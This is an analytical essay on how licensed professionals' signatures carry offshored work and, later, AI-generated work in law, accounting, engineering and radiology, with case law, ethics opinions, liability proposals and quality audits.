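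The opinion does not bind lawyers, but Hierschbiel told those in Oregon that it was a useful guide where the state's rules matched the model rules. In 2012 the association's House of Delegates added some of the opinion's substance to the official comments on the model rules but left the rules themselves unchanged. ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* reports that lawyers should ordinarily get a client's informed consent before hiring lawyers from outside the firm. When they use outside non-lawyers, the new comment says they should make reasonable efforts to ensure that the arrangement fits their ethical duties. The sponsors acknowledged that outsourcing was controversial at a time when lawyers were short of jobs, and described the changes as "neither an endorsement nor a rejection". The association later applied the same approach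 to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512.

### Supervision across ten time zones

Ham mainly complained that the bar associations had applied rules meant for local help to foreign companies. Florida's rules, for instance, require a lawyer to supervise employees directly. Ham asked how a lawyer could do that with staff "ten time zones away", and whether a telephone interview is enough or the lawyer has to go and watch them work. He found no consensus on these questions. The most practical advice at the time came from the outsourcing companies, which wanted lawyers' business. Prism Legal made a similar point about New York, where lawyers had to be "vigilant and creative" in supervising foreign workers, but nobody had defined either word.

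The New York City Bar came to share some of this criticism. In a 2009 report, it said that the opinions approved of offshoring without explaining how a lawyer could meet the conditions. It also discussed problems that do not arise with a paralegal in the same office. In most civil law countries, including much of continental Europe, a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged, so a court or regulator can demand to see them. Indian law generally doesn't protect them either. Some governments can also seize property much more freely than American authorities can. The Bar advised lawyers to learn these differences and make up for them by contract.

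Ham pointed out that if a contract doesn't specify where to settle disputes, they may end up in a foreign court whose law gives the client less protection. He cites a data manager in Bangalore who refused to return an American company's data unless the company dropped its legal claims against him. In 2008 an American law firm sued the President and several outsourcing companies, arguing that sending data abroad might waive the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The firm withdrew the case before any court ruled on the question.

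Ham and the city bar both suggested bringing the licensed person closer to the work. Ham recommended hiring overseas companies with managers who hold an American licence, and some firms had already put American lawyers in charge of the offices doing the work. The city bar suggested that firms set up their own subsidiaries abroad or hire foreign lawyers directly. NightHawk had solved the same problem by moving American radiologists to Sydney.

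Ham was right that the early guidance was thin. He wrote before Formal Opinion 08-451 appeared, and said afterwards that it had not changed his views. The opinion offers practical steps, but it presents most of them as things a lawyer "should consider" or "may wish" to do. Lawyers are still responsible for the work when the guidance is vague. A lawyer who files a bad brief cannot excuse it by saying the rules didn't specify how closely to supervise work done abroad, so a cautious one will probably check more than a fixed checklist would require.

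The system is weaker where the lawyer has a reason not to look closely. Ham worried that a client who presses for savings can push a firm into sending out work it should keep, especially if a company's purchasing department makes the decision instead of its lawyers. He also warned about companies that promised documents "ready to file with the court", because a busy lawyer might then be tempted to file them unread.

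### Accountants and the tax return

Accountants had more confidential information to protect, since a tax return contains a client's income, family details and Social Security number. At first they did not have to volunteer that work was sent abroad. In 2004, Accounting Today's *Hope They Don't Ask Policy* criticised an article that said telling clients about an outside provider was at the accountant's "sole discretion", unless the client asked.

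The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main national body for licensed accountants, proposed new ethics rulings in August 2004 and adopted them in January 2005. Accounting Today's *AICPA adopts new ethics requirements for members who outsource* reports that members must tell clients, preferably in writing, before sharing confidential information with an outside provider, and that they are responsible for everything the provider does. Accounting Today's *News Briefs* adds that members need a contract binding the provider to confidentiality and reasonable assurance that it has procedures to prevent leaks.

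The ruling, as quoted in *Deficiencies in the Code of Conduct* (Desai and Roberts, 2012), says that a member "should" inform the client that the member "may" use an outside provider. This is weaker than the requirement Accounting Today reported, that members must say the firm *will* use one. A firm that sent every return to India could comply by telling clients that it might use a third party, without mentioning India. The ruling also did not apply to a provider that the firm controlled, according to the text quoted in the *APES GN30 Technical Analysis Paper* (2012) from APESB, Australia's accounting ethics board. The disclosure requirement therefore did not cover a large firm's own office in India.

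The committee that drafted the rulings received 49 letters, some of them scathing. One accountant called the phrase about what a firm "may" do "utterly whimpish" and predicted that firms would bury it in small print. Another called undisclosed offshoring "a time bomb waiting to go off." The conduct committee of California's accounting society objected to letting each member choose how to disclose offshoring, and said that hiding it for fear of losing clients was against the public interest. The Texas licensing board argued that a confidentiality contract could not replace consent when the provider was outside the reach of American courts. An AICPA committee on information technology doubted that members had the technical knowledge to inspect a provider's security.

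Desai and Roberts conclude that the AICPA was trying to conceal offshoring to protect the profession's income. Their evidence about the wording is strong, but their evidence about motive is weaker, because the AICPA also had a principled argument that a member's duties are the same whether the provider is in Ohio or India. But that is not a reason to withhold the provider's location from the client.

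In December 2005 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, proposed requiring tax preparers to get a client's consent before sending return data abroad. The AICPA opposed this, and one of its officials told a congressional subcommittee in April 2006 that the IRS should adopt the institute's approach, which protected taxpayers "while accommodating modern business practices". According to The Tax Adviser, lawyers and accountants also argued that no special consent was necessary. The IRS went ahead, and its rules took effect at the start of 2009.

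The Internal Revenue Service's *Permissible disclosures or uses without consent of the taxpayer* (2016) gives examples of when a firm needs a client's consent to share a tax return. An employee may send the return to a colleague in another state without consent, but not to a colleague in the firm's foreign office. The firm also needs consent to let a foreign contractor view the return on a screen, even if the data stay on a server in the United States and the contractor cannot download or print anything.

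An American firm may send a return to another American company for processing without the client's consent, as long as that company makes no "substantive determinations", meaning that it does not analyse, interpret or apply the law. Sending the same routine processing abroad requires consent. The IRS was therefore regulating where the data went, not the competence of Indian preparers.

Social Security numbers get extra protection, as a preparer may send one abroad only if the client consents and both preparers have adequate data safeguards. MY-CPE's *7216 Consent Format*, a vendor's template, warns that federal agencies may be unable to enforce American privacy law against an overseas preparer. It also says that consent lasts for a year unless the client specifies otherwise.

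Clients may sign this form without much thought, but those who read it learn that their return may leave the country and that they can refuse. The AICPA ruling did not guarantee this. The profession had fought the stronger rule and accepted it because a government agency imposed it. This fits poorly with the supervision view, according to which professions set the conditions under which outsiders do their work. Accountants still signed the returns, but the disclosure requirement they set themselves allowed firms to disclose little.

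### The transcriber in Pakistan

Medical transcription showed the weakness of a promise passed down a chain of contractors. On 7 October 2003 the University of California, San Francisco received an email from a woman in Pakistan who had been typing up its doctors' notes. She threatened to put patients' records on the internet and attached some of the doctors' dictation as proof.

California Healthline's *Transcriber Threatened To Post Medical Information From University of California-San Francisco*, a summary of the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting, describes how the files reached the transcriber who made the threat. UCSF hired a company in Sausalito, California, that it had worked with for 20 years. That company passed work to a transcriber in Florida, who passed it to a man in Texas, who sent it to Pakistan. UCSF and the Sausalito company both said they hadn't known any of the work would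 go abroad.

The Texan allegedly owed the transcriber $500. The woman in Florida agreed to pay part of it, and the next day the transcriber withdrew her threat and wrote that she had destroyed the files. UCSF never received proof that she had. Robert Wachter, who worked there, later recalled that she had wanted a raise, but the Chronicle's account of unpaid wages is more detailed and was written closer to the event.

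Liz Figueroa, a state senator, responded with a plan to bar anyone from sending Californian patients' information abroad, according to PLANSPONSOR's *CA State Senator Wants Transcription Records Kept in USA*. Her 2004 bill was milder. Subcontractors would have had to treat private information as carefully as if they were working in California, or risk standing trial there, as she described it in an article summarised in California Healthline's *California Privacy Laws Should Apply Broadly to State Residents’ Medical Information*. California would probably have struggled to bring a typist in Pakistan to court.

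Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he called it well intentioned but said he vetoed it because of an ambiguity that might conflict with the state's financial privacy law. Chorneau (2004), in *Schwarzenegger rejects bills to stem offshoring jobs*, reported that he also vetoed a ban on state contractors moving work abroad and two other measures meant to make offshoring harder.

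With no new law, UCSF relied on its contracts. It first required transcription companies to give notice before subcontracting. By 2006, contractors had to guarantee in writing that they would use only domestic subcontractors, as Wachter explained in Henkel (2006), *X-Ray Has Left the Building*. This rule was stricter than any that legislators managed to pass. Heartland, an American company, took the opposite lesson when Indian workers made a similar threat over its files in 2004. Its spokesman said that no patient information had been at risk and that the episode "shows that the system works", according to California Healthline's *Indian Workers Threaten To Expose Confidential U.S. Medical Files*.

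The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, then surveyed the contractors and state agencies that run the main public health insurance programmes to find out how well they knew where their data went (*Privacy*, 2006). Only one contractor and one state agency said they sent work abroad directly. But 33 of the private insurers in Medicare knew that their American vendors had sent patient information offshore, and 57% of these insurers did not know whether their largest vendors had passed it on to anyone else.

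Federal privacy law requires a health insurer to sign a contract that binds its vendor to protect patients' information, but does not require the insurer to check that the vendor does so. Privacy experts recommended vetting vendors, monitoring them and finding out about their subcontractors. Only 27% of the Medicare insurers the GAO surveyed reported doing all of this. The figure was 60% for the contractors of the military's health programme, though there were very few of them. More than 40% of all respondents had recently had a privacy breach, but the GAO did not ask how serious the breaches were.

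Most of this was clerical work such as processing claims, so the survey can't show how carefully lawyers or accountants supervise. It does show how easily a company can be responsible for work it knows little about. Each insurer remained answerable for its patients' data, but more than half could not have said who had it. The federal health agency soon required Medicare insurers and state agencies to report breaches to it, as GAO had recommended. Those reports help after a leak but don't show where the files are.

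### The engineer's seal

Engineers and architects sign off on drawings with a seal, a stamp that identifies the licensed person responsible. American states require that person to have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The Alabama Administrative Code defines this as direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility, and requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical policy and design. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* reserves some engineering decisions for professional engineers. CSI (2024), a construction industry institute, stresses that the requirement, which also covers architects, applies at every stage of a project, including work that never needs a seal.

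The National Society of Professional Engineers says an engineer in responsible charge must take an active part "from conception to completion". Only reviewing drawings after others have prepared them does not qualify. The society's code also forbids engineers to sign any plan "not prepared under their direction and control."

Its ethics board has applied this to work done within the United States. In a 1986 case described by NSPE, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that others had drawn under his general supervision. He trusted the people he had hired, and the firm was too big for him to check each plan in detail. The board thought he should not seal plans he had neither prepared nor checked in detail. In another case, a public agency made most of the design decisions, outsourced the drawings and expected the contractor's engineer to seal them. NSPE described this as potential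 "plan-stamping", which is unethical, and suggested that the agency's own engineers seal the drawings.

State boards can take away an engineer's licence, but the society cannot. It is harder to find out how often boards punish engineers for sealing other people's work, so these rules are better evidence of what the profession demands than of how engineers behave.

The engineers' standard is much harder to meet from a distance than the lawyers'. The Los Angeles lawyer could buy a finished brief, verify it, correct it and file it. An engineer who bought a finished bridge design from India and checked every figure would still have become involved too late to seal it under NSPE's definition. Wipro's drafting scheme for American radiologists would fail the same test. One plausible reason is that a brief sets out its whole argument for a reviewer and an opposing lawyer to attack, while a drawing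 shows only the option the designer chose, not the soil conditions or the rejected alternatives.

A profession can therefore keep the right to sign under either standard, but only the engineers' standard also keeps much of the work with the person who signs. An Indian office can draw what an American engineer has designed, and can help with the design if the American directs it throughout. The American's time then limits how much work can move abroad.

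In 2024 North Carolina's engineering licensing board (NCBELS) removed the word "employee" from its sealing rule, according to its *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024). Engineers there can now apparently take responsible charge of work by people on another firm's payroll, which would make it easier to use an outside drafting company. The board had already accepted that supervision could take place "face to face or by other means of communication". But the rule still requires direct control and personal supervision, and the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work.

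## Whether a licensed signature can carry work done by software

The lawyers' standard for offshore work was the easiest of the professions' standards to extend to software, because it let a lawyer buy finished work, check it and file it. The American Bar Association's ethics committee extended it in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI. The committee cites its 2008 opinion on outsourcing, Formal Opinion 08-451, and tells lawyers to vet an AI vendor much as they would vet a contractor in India. This includes looking into the vendor's credentials and data security, getting a confidentiality agreement and finding out where they could sue if the vendor broke it.

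### What the bar association added for software

In 2008 the committee told lawyers to scrutinise some contractors' work more closely than others', but not how much of it they had to read. In 2024 it gave the example of a lawyer who wants an AI tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read the rest. The committee added that a tool built for legal work may need less checking if the lawyer has had good results with it. The Bar Examiner notes that the committee gave no single answer on how much to verify, since that depends on the tool and the task, and reads the opinion as making uncritical reliance "almost certainly malpractice".

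Lawyers may also start from an analysis or draft that software produced, but they may not rely on software alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. The committee therefore accepts sampling for material that a lawyer will go on to use, but not for the advice itself.

Two other conditions are stricter than the ones accountants set themselves for offshoring. Fisher, in *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, reports that the committee wants informed consent before a lawyer puts a client's secrets into such a tool, and that a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers also usually may not charge clients for learning to use AI. If they bill by the hour, they may charge for instructing the tool and checking its output, but not for the hours it saved.

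*Synthetic Thought* (Lawrence 2025), a student note in Georgetown's legal ethics journal, calls the opinion "fairly broad ranging but necessarily shallow". Lawrence favours letting lawyers use AI under much the same rules as before, but doubts that anyone knows what some of those rules require. Under a 2019 resolution of the association, for instance, lawyers are expected to understand how AI "produces results". Lawrence's example is a program that seemed to tell dogs from wolves but was really detecting snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. (In the best-known version, the researchers chose the pictures to cause this fault.) A reviewer who tested the program on similar pictures would have passed it.

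Even if a lawyer checks a fair sample of 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to 58 bad summaries in a set of 1,000 contracts. To rule out an error rate above 1%, the lawyer would need to check about 300 summaries without finding a mistake. These figures also assume that the unread contracts resemble the sample and that the vendor has not changed the software since the test. A paralegal in Mumbai who had handled 50 contracts well would probably notice if the next one was unusual and ask about it.

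### How sign-off limits the savings

Let *c* be the cost of having a professional do the whole task, *p* the price of the outside provider, and *r* the share of *c* that the professional then spends on review. The task now costs *p* + *rc* instead of *c*, so the saving, as a share of *c*, is:

saving = 1 − (*p*/*c* + *r*)

The figures below are invented, with *c* set at $50 for reading one scan.

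| Arrangement | Provider's price | Cost of review | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore read, full second read | $45 | $50 | $95 | −90% |
| AI read, 40% review | $2 | $20 | $22 | 56% |
| AI read, 10% review | $2 | $5 | $7 | 86% |
| AI read, no review | $2 | $0 | $2 | 96% |

A practice that bought the offshore read would lose 90% on these terms. Real practices accepted such losses to avoid working at night. They kept the second read, even though it cost more, because payers reimbursed only the second read.

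Software changes who gains from a shorter review. When AI drafts the report, the practice earns the full fee whether the radiologist spends ten minutes on it or one, so it keeps whatever it saves on review, at least until payers cut the fee. The price of the software hardly matters. Making the AI read free would raise the saving at 40% review only from 56% to 60%, while cutting review to 10% would raise it to 86%. A manager trying to save money will therefore soon try to cut the radiologist's time.

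Fear of being sued discourages such cuts, but only weakly. Cutting review from 40% to 10% saves $15 a scan. If each extra successful claim costs $300,000 (also an invented figure), the cut saves money overall unless it causes more than one extra successful claim per 20,000 scans, which is about as many as an American radiologist reads in a year and a half. A small practice could therefore review too little for years without noticing a problem, especially as many missed findings never lead to a claim.

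Lawyers who charge a fixed fee have the same incentive to spend less time checking. Those who bill by the hour don't, because they are paid for that time, though their clients may object to the bill.

### How well people check

Invented citations are a good test of review because a lawyer only has to look up the case to catch one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a filing in a federal court where he was not admitted to practise. A colleague who was admitted signed the filing without checking the cases, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

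Lawyers kept filing invented citations after they all had reason to know better. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case from February 2025, eight of the nine cases cited in a motion were invented. The judge fined the lawyer who had drafted it with his firm's own AI tool $3,000, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on a motion they had not checked. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, decided in California that May, a lawyer used AI tools, some of them made for lawyers, to prepare an outline. He sent it to another firm, which worked it into a brief without checking the 27 citations, about nine of which were wrong. The retired judge handling the dispute ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 and said he had nearly relied on the invented cases.

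Judges have begun to doubt that fines are enough. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, removed three lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. One had added ChatGPT's citations to motions that carried the others' names. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still had to fine a lawyer over invented quotations in a brief.

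These cases don't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody counts the briefs they did check. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving invented material. Many of them concerned people without a lawyer, and courts receive millions of filings a year. The cases are better evidence of how review fails. Each signer assumed that someone else had checked, much as each company in the chain that led to the Pakistani transcriber did. The cases also show that a signature still makes the signer answerable afterwards, since the signers were punished.

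Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale found in 2024 that even research tools made for lawyers, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Later versions may be much better, but the result gave little support to the ethics committee's suggestion, made the same year, that such tools may need less checking.

Experiments also suggest that doctors often fail to correct bad advice from software. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output, and then six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors with sound advice. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues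 (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time, compared with about 80% when it was right.

Experiments that plant errors may exaggerate the harm, since no hospital would keep software that was wrong on half its cases. But a reviewer who sees one error in several hundred reports may find it harder to stay alert than one who expects errors.

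Reviewers may also get worse at the work they are checking. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so some other change may have caused the drop. Still, a drop of that size within months is worrying for any system that relies on a doctor to catch the software's mistakes.

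### The AMA's liability brief

Doctors have started to question how much responsibility their signature should carry. On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a brief on liability for clinical AI that would assign responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Developers would answer for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of its development and use is outside their control.

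Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses, so a clinic could have to pay for a vendor's mistake.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. A hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. Most of this is not new. An older AMA policy, reprinted by Nashville Medical News, held that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept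 liability for its misdiagnoses, and that anyone who makes AI compulsory must take on "all applicable liability".

Current practice is less favourable to doctors. An AMA attorney told a panel that most people still think a doctor who uses AI is ultimately responsible for the outcome, according to Medical Economics. An article on KevinMD (2026), a site for doctors' opinion pieces, complained that software generates the reasoning, the vendor disclaims it and the clinician signs. Courts have sometimes enforced that arrangement. Bettelheim cites an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, where the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts are now concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do.

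The AMA's argument is strong when the doctor could not have known that the software was wrong. Software that sorts emergency patients might misjudge a case before any doctor sees it, or recommend a treatment based on incomplete laboratory results. A lawyer who bought research from India, by contrast, could check it by reading the cases it cited.

The case for shielding doctors is weaker where the doctor could have checked the AI's work. The AMA's June policies put AI under doctors' direction because doctors' judgement protects patients, and a legal shield would give them less reason to use it. Much would depend on what "as intended" means. A vendor could write in its instructions that a doctor must verify every output, and then almost any missed error would count as misuse. The shield would then give doctors little protection, and the vendor would be about as safe as the one in Alabama. If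 the law ignored such instructions, a doctor who approved reports unread might escape liability. The Cicero Institute's bill, which caps some damages, would protect companies instead. In either case, the injured patient could have trouble collecting from the party that the law shields.

Juries may also punish doctors for disagreeing with the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 73% did when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. Telling jurors how often the software raised false alarms reduced the effect. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to go along with the software even when it seems wrong, which makes the review less independent.

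### What insurers will cover

Some malpractice contracts cover only readings that a physician has "reviewed and authenticated," so the signature remains a condition of coverage, as it was when insurers covered the virtual residents. The wording specifies who must review a scan but not how long the review must take. An insurer may not examine the review closely until there is a claim, when it has a reason to find the review inadequate.

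Insurers of ordinary businesses have been more nervous. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley wrote its "Absolute" exclusion for company directors' cover and for errors-and-omissions cover, which protects businesses against claims of faulty service. Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions may leave a hospital or vendor uninsured for the share of liability that the AMA wants it to bear, though they do not remove a doctor's malpractice cover. This possible gap strengthens the AMA's case for compulsory insurance.

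In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, through a start-up called Armilla, which assesses the software first. This cover depends on how the software performs, so an insurer that trusts its own tests might eventually care less about a licensed professional's signature.

### When review becomes sampling

A radiologist who checks one in ten AI-read scans has approved a process. The other nine scans were read by autonomous AI, even if the radiologist's name is on all ten reports, because no professional approved those individual cases. NSPE would call the engineering equivalent plan-stamping.

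Professionals who check only a sample of the software's work can still be legally liable for the rest. A lawyer who tested a tool on 50 contracts can be sued over a summary it got wrong, and courts have been unsympathetic to signers who blame the software. But the AMA's test would move liability away from a professional who samples. A radiologist who never saw a scan had no information about it and no chance to prevent the mistake, so liability would pass to the developer and to the hospital that set the rate of checking. A payer might then question whether the radiologist's signature serves any purpose.

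Medicine has a precedent for review by sampling that works tolerably well. In American laboratories, trained technologists read Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer. A doctor must examine the slides that look abnormal, but most normal ones never reach a doctor. Federal rules require a pathologist or qualified supervisor to re-examine at least 10% of the normal slides, including some from high-risk patients. The rules also hold the laboratory and its director responsible for the results. The person responsible for the work is therefore responsible for the process too, and a regulator that gains nothing from a shorter review sets the minimum.

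Formal Opinion 512 lets the lawyer decide how large a sample to check, and the malpractice contracts require a review without saying how thorough it must be. In both cases, the people who decide how much to check often save money by checking less. Sampling seems safe enough for contract summaries, which a lawyer will read again before giving advice. For a scan that nobody else will look at, a signature backed only by sampling is a promise of compensation if something goes wrong, and the patient loses the second reading that the nighthawk system provided.

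## How much quality evidence changed the rules

Checking only a sample of the work makes sense if someone can show that the rest is good, and offshore firms had to show this too. Radiology produced most of the evidence, because two people read each overnight scan and a company could count how often they disagreed. If good results opened reserved work to foreign professionals, a developer with a convincing trial of its software can hope for the same. The supervision view gives little reason for that hope, since professions admit people by their training, but the discontinuity view gives more, because a developer can test one program on thousands of past cases.

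### Counting disagreements

Studies usually compared the preliminary read with the next morning's final read and counted the differences that local radiologists reported. Galloway (2011), then chief radiologist at Imaging Partners in Britain, describes a large early example that Wong and colleagues published in 2005. Ten radiologists at an American remote-reading company read 124,870 scans, and the client hospitals disagreed with 1.0% of the readings. The disagreement rate was highest for body CT scans, at 2.1%.

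Later studies reported even lower discrepancy rates. *Longitudinal Study of Quality Metrics* (Michel and Shields, 2010) covered 4.9 million preliminary reads at Virtual Radiologic. Local radiologists sent back 0.36% of them. A company committee decided that about two-fifths of those cases were trivial or not discrepancies, which left 0.21%. Michel was an officer and shareholder of the company, and Shields worked there. *Systematic survey of discrepancy rates in an international teleradiology service* (Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2011) reported confirmed errors in 0.18% of 126,449 scans. Arjun Kalyanpur of Teleradiology Solutions was a co-author.

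These rates depend on local radiologists reporting every difference they notice. A radiologist who adds a small finding to the final report has little reason to notify the nighthawk company as well. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the underreporting by adapting the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unevenly income is distributed. They concluded that clinically significant errors were still below 1%, but the true rate could be several times the one they had counted.

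Studies that did not rely on such reports found much more disagreement. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* compared 7,209 preliminary reports with a reference report for each scan. Clinically important differences were about as common in remote reads as in hospital reads (6.1%).

| Study | Scans read remotely | How differences came to light | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
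| Wong and colleagues | 124,870 | Client hospitals reported them | 1.0% |
| Michel and Shields | 4,879,715 | Client hospitals reported them and a company committee reviewed them | 0.21% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 126,449 | Local radiologists' final reports, with a company review | 0.18% |
| *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* | 1,700 | Researchers compared the reports with a reference report | 5.8% |

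Even a real disagreement may not be the remote reader's fault. Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiology interpretations may differ from final reads* describes a study of 550 CT scans in Fresno, California. About 6% of cases had major disagreements, but the researchers attributed only eight of these to the remote reader.

In a British audit of almost 5,000 emergency abdominal CT scans, collected from 109 hospital departments in 2013, remote radiologists made significantly more major errors than local consultants, and more than local trainees, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Teleradiologist responds to audit of CT reports*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Audit finds high discrepancy rate in teleradiologists' reports* quotes one of the auditors as saying that members of the Royal College of Radiologists had complained about outsourced reports. Hospitals short of radiologists still kept buying the service.

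The American studies also provide little evidence about radiologists trained only in India, because nearly all nighthawk readers were American-certified. Insurers would not cover other readers unless a certified reviewer checked their work, so the rule prevented companies from gathering the evidence that might have changed it. *Teleradiology International White Paper*, by a task force of the American College of Radiology, accepted that American certification was "only one method of demonstrating these skills". It recommended that contracts disclose whether offshore readers were certified.

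The order of events in the United States suggests that the studies had little effect on the rules. Wong's results appeared in 2005, and two years later CMS spelled out that Medicare would not pay for any reading done abroad. Regulators eased the vetting of remote doctors in 2011, but they did so to help small and rural hospitals.

### The reconstruction trial

One Indian firm did win American work by proving that it could do the job. Levy and Yu describe how Firm B, probably Wipro, came to build three-dimensional models for a large teaching hospital, probably Massachusetts General. The hospital's laboratory received two or three requests a day when it opened in 1999 and more than 50 a day within two years. Its technologists needed six to nine months of extra training, other hospitals sometimes poached them, and nights and weekends were very hard to staff.

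The laboratory's director met Firm B in 2003. For the next seven months the hospital kept making all its own models, while the firm duplicated the night and weekend ones for free. The laboratory's staff criticised each batch, and doctors did not use the firm's models during the trial. The hospital already had written protocols for choices such as how to combine slices taken at different angles, so the firm had definite rules to follow. When the staff could no longer tell the two sets apart, the hospital hired the firm.

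The hospital could act on the result because the work was not reserved. Good readings could not get Firm B's virtual residents accepted, because the insurers' condition concerned credentials. Even the firm in the successful trial got only night and weekend work, because it charged more than the hospital paid for weekday work and the laboratory did not want to separate its technologists from the researchers and doctors who helped them develop new methods.

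### A British rule that loosened after a bad audit

Britain let an outside company read NHS scans before it had evidence about the company's work. The contract with Alliance Medical required the service to start within 16 weeks. The company's readers had to be on the British specialist register and, at first, work within the EU.

The Royal College of Radiologists compared Alliance with two NHS hospitals in January 2005. Alliance took longer to produce reports, and the reviewers rated its reports lower for language and slightly lower for clinical opinion. Alliance then received permission to use registered radiologists outside the EU if the patient agreed. The location rule therefore seems to have loosened after a poor result. The change let Alliance use more native English speakers, several of whom had trained in Britain.

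A second audit that November covered 110 scans, 61 of them from Alliance. Four radiologists scored them out of 5, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Further comparison of the technical merit and quality of the reports* (2006) gives these averages:

| | Alliance, January 2005 | Alliance, November 2005 | NHS hospitals, November 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to report | 9.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Technical quality | 3.69 | 4.17 | 4.13 |
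| Language | 3.88 | 4.32 | 4.50 |
| Clinical opinion | 3.80 | 4.17 | 4.08 |

The reviewers found three fairly serious errors in Alliance's reports and two in the hospitals', too few to show a difference. Alliance's patients were also probably easier cases, since they had to be well enough to use a mobile scanner. One of the NHS hospitals had sent a few of its own scans abroad because it was short of staff. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed. On one report, two of the four missed a slipped disc, while the other two considered its omission a major error, and their scores ranged from 1 to 4.

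In *Performance Improvement in Reporting MRI*, Golding, Webster and Dixon (2009) say regular audits raised scores almost to the maximum by the third year of what appears to be the same programme. But the study had no unaudited comparison group, and Alliance had also changed its readers.

Many British doctors did not rely on the outside reports because they did not know the readers and found the style unfamiliar. Local radiologists therefore reported many scans again, according to Dixon and Webster (2007), who helped run the programme. Meanwhile, the programme's capacity was growing from 120,000 scans a year to more than 450,000. Better audits probably made the growth easier to defend, but Dixon and Webster attributed the outsourcing to a shortage. They still thought readers should register in every country whose patients they served.

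### Singapore chose first and tested afterwards

Singapore's law already let clinics send examinations to any foreign organisation that an approved body had accredited. Balaji Sadasivan, a health minister, announced a pilot with an Indian company in September 2005, while the ministry and the College of Radiologists were still working out how to accredit and audit such companies. In *Launch of CT Centre*, Sadasivan (2005) gave lower costs as one reason for the pilot.

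The College had approved the company by March 2006. It could have said no, but the government had already decided that a foreign company could do the work. The Singapore Ministry of Health told the public that teleradiology often produced better reports, but gave no figures. It does not appear to have published the results of the double-blind tests it promised that March. Opposition continued after the College's approval. In May, "Globalisation of Medicine", an article in the Singapore Medical Association's magazine, *SMA News*, described the outsourcing as radiologists' biggest concern.

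Outsourcing in Britain brought more scrutiny of local doctors, as it had in Singapore. Dixon and Webster thought the audits of outsourced scans had probably led to better audits across the NHS.

### Whether licensing improves quality

Good results did not change who could qualify as a radiologist in any of the three countries. That would be reasonable if a licence were itself good evidence of quality, but economists' findings on this are mixed.

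*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues) studied home services that customers hired through a website, and found that stricter licensing went with higher prices but not with happier customers. The midwife study is probably the better guide to medicine, because customers can judge a painted wall much more easily than a medical scan.

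Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, compared doctors with nurse practitioners in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Doctors used fewer resources and got better results on average. But performance varied more within each profession than between the two, and in 38% of random pairs the nurse practitioner did better than the doctor. A rule based on credentials can therefore raise the average and still exclude many people who would do good work.

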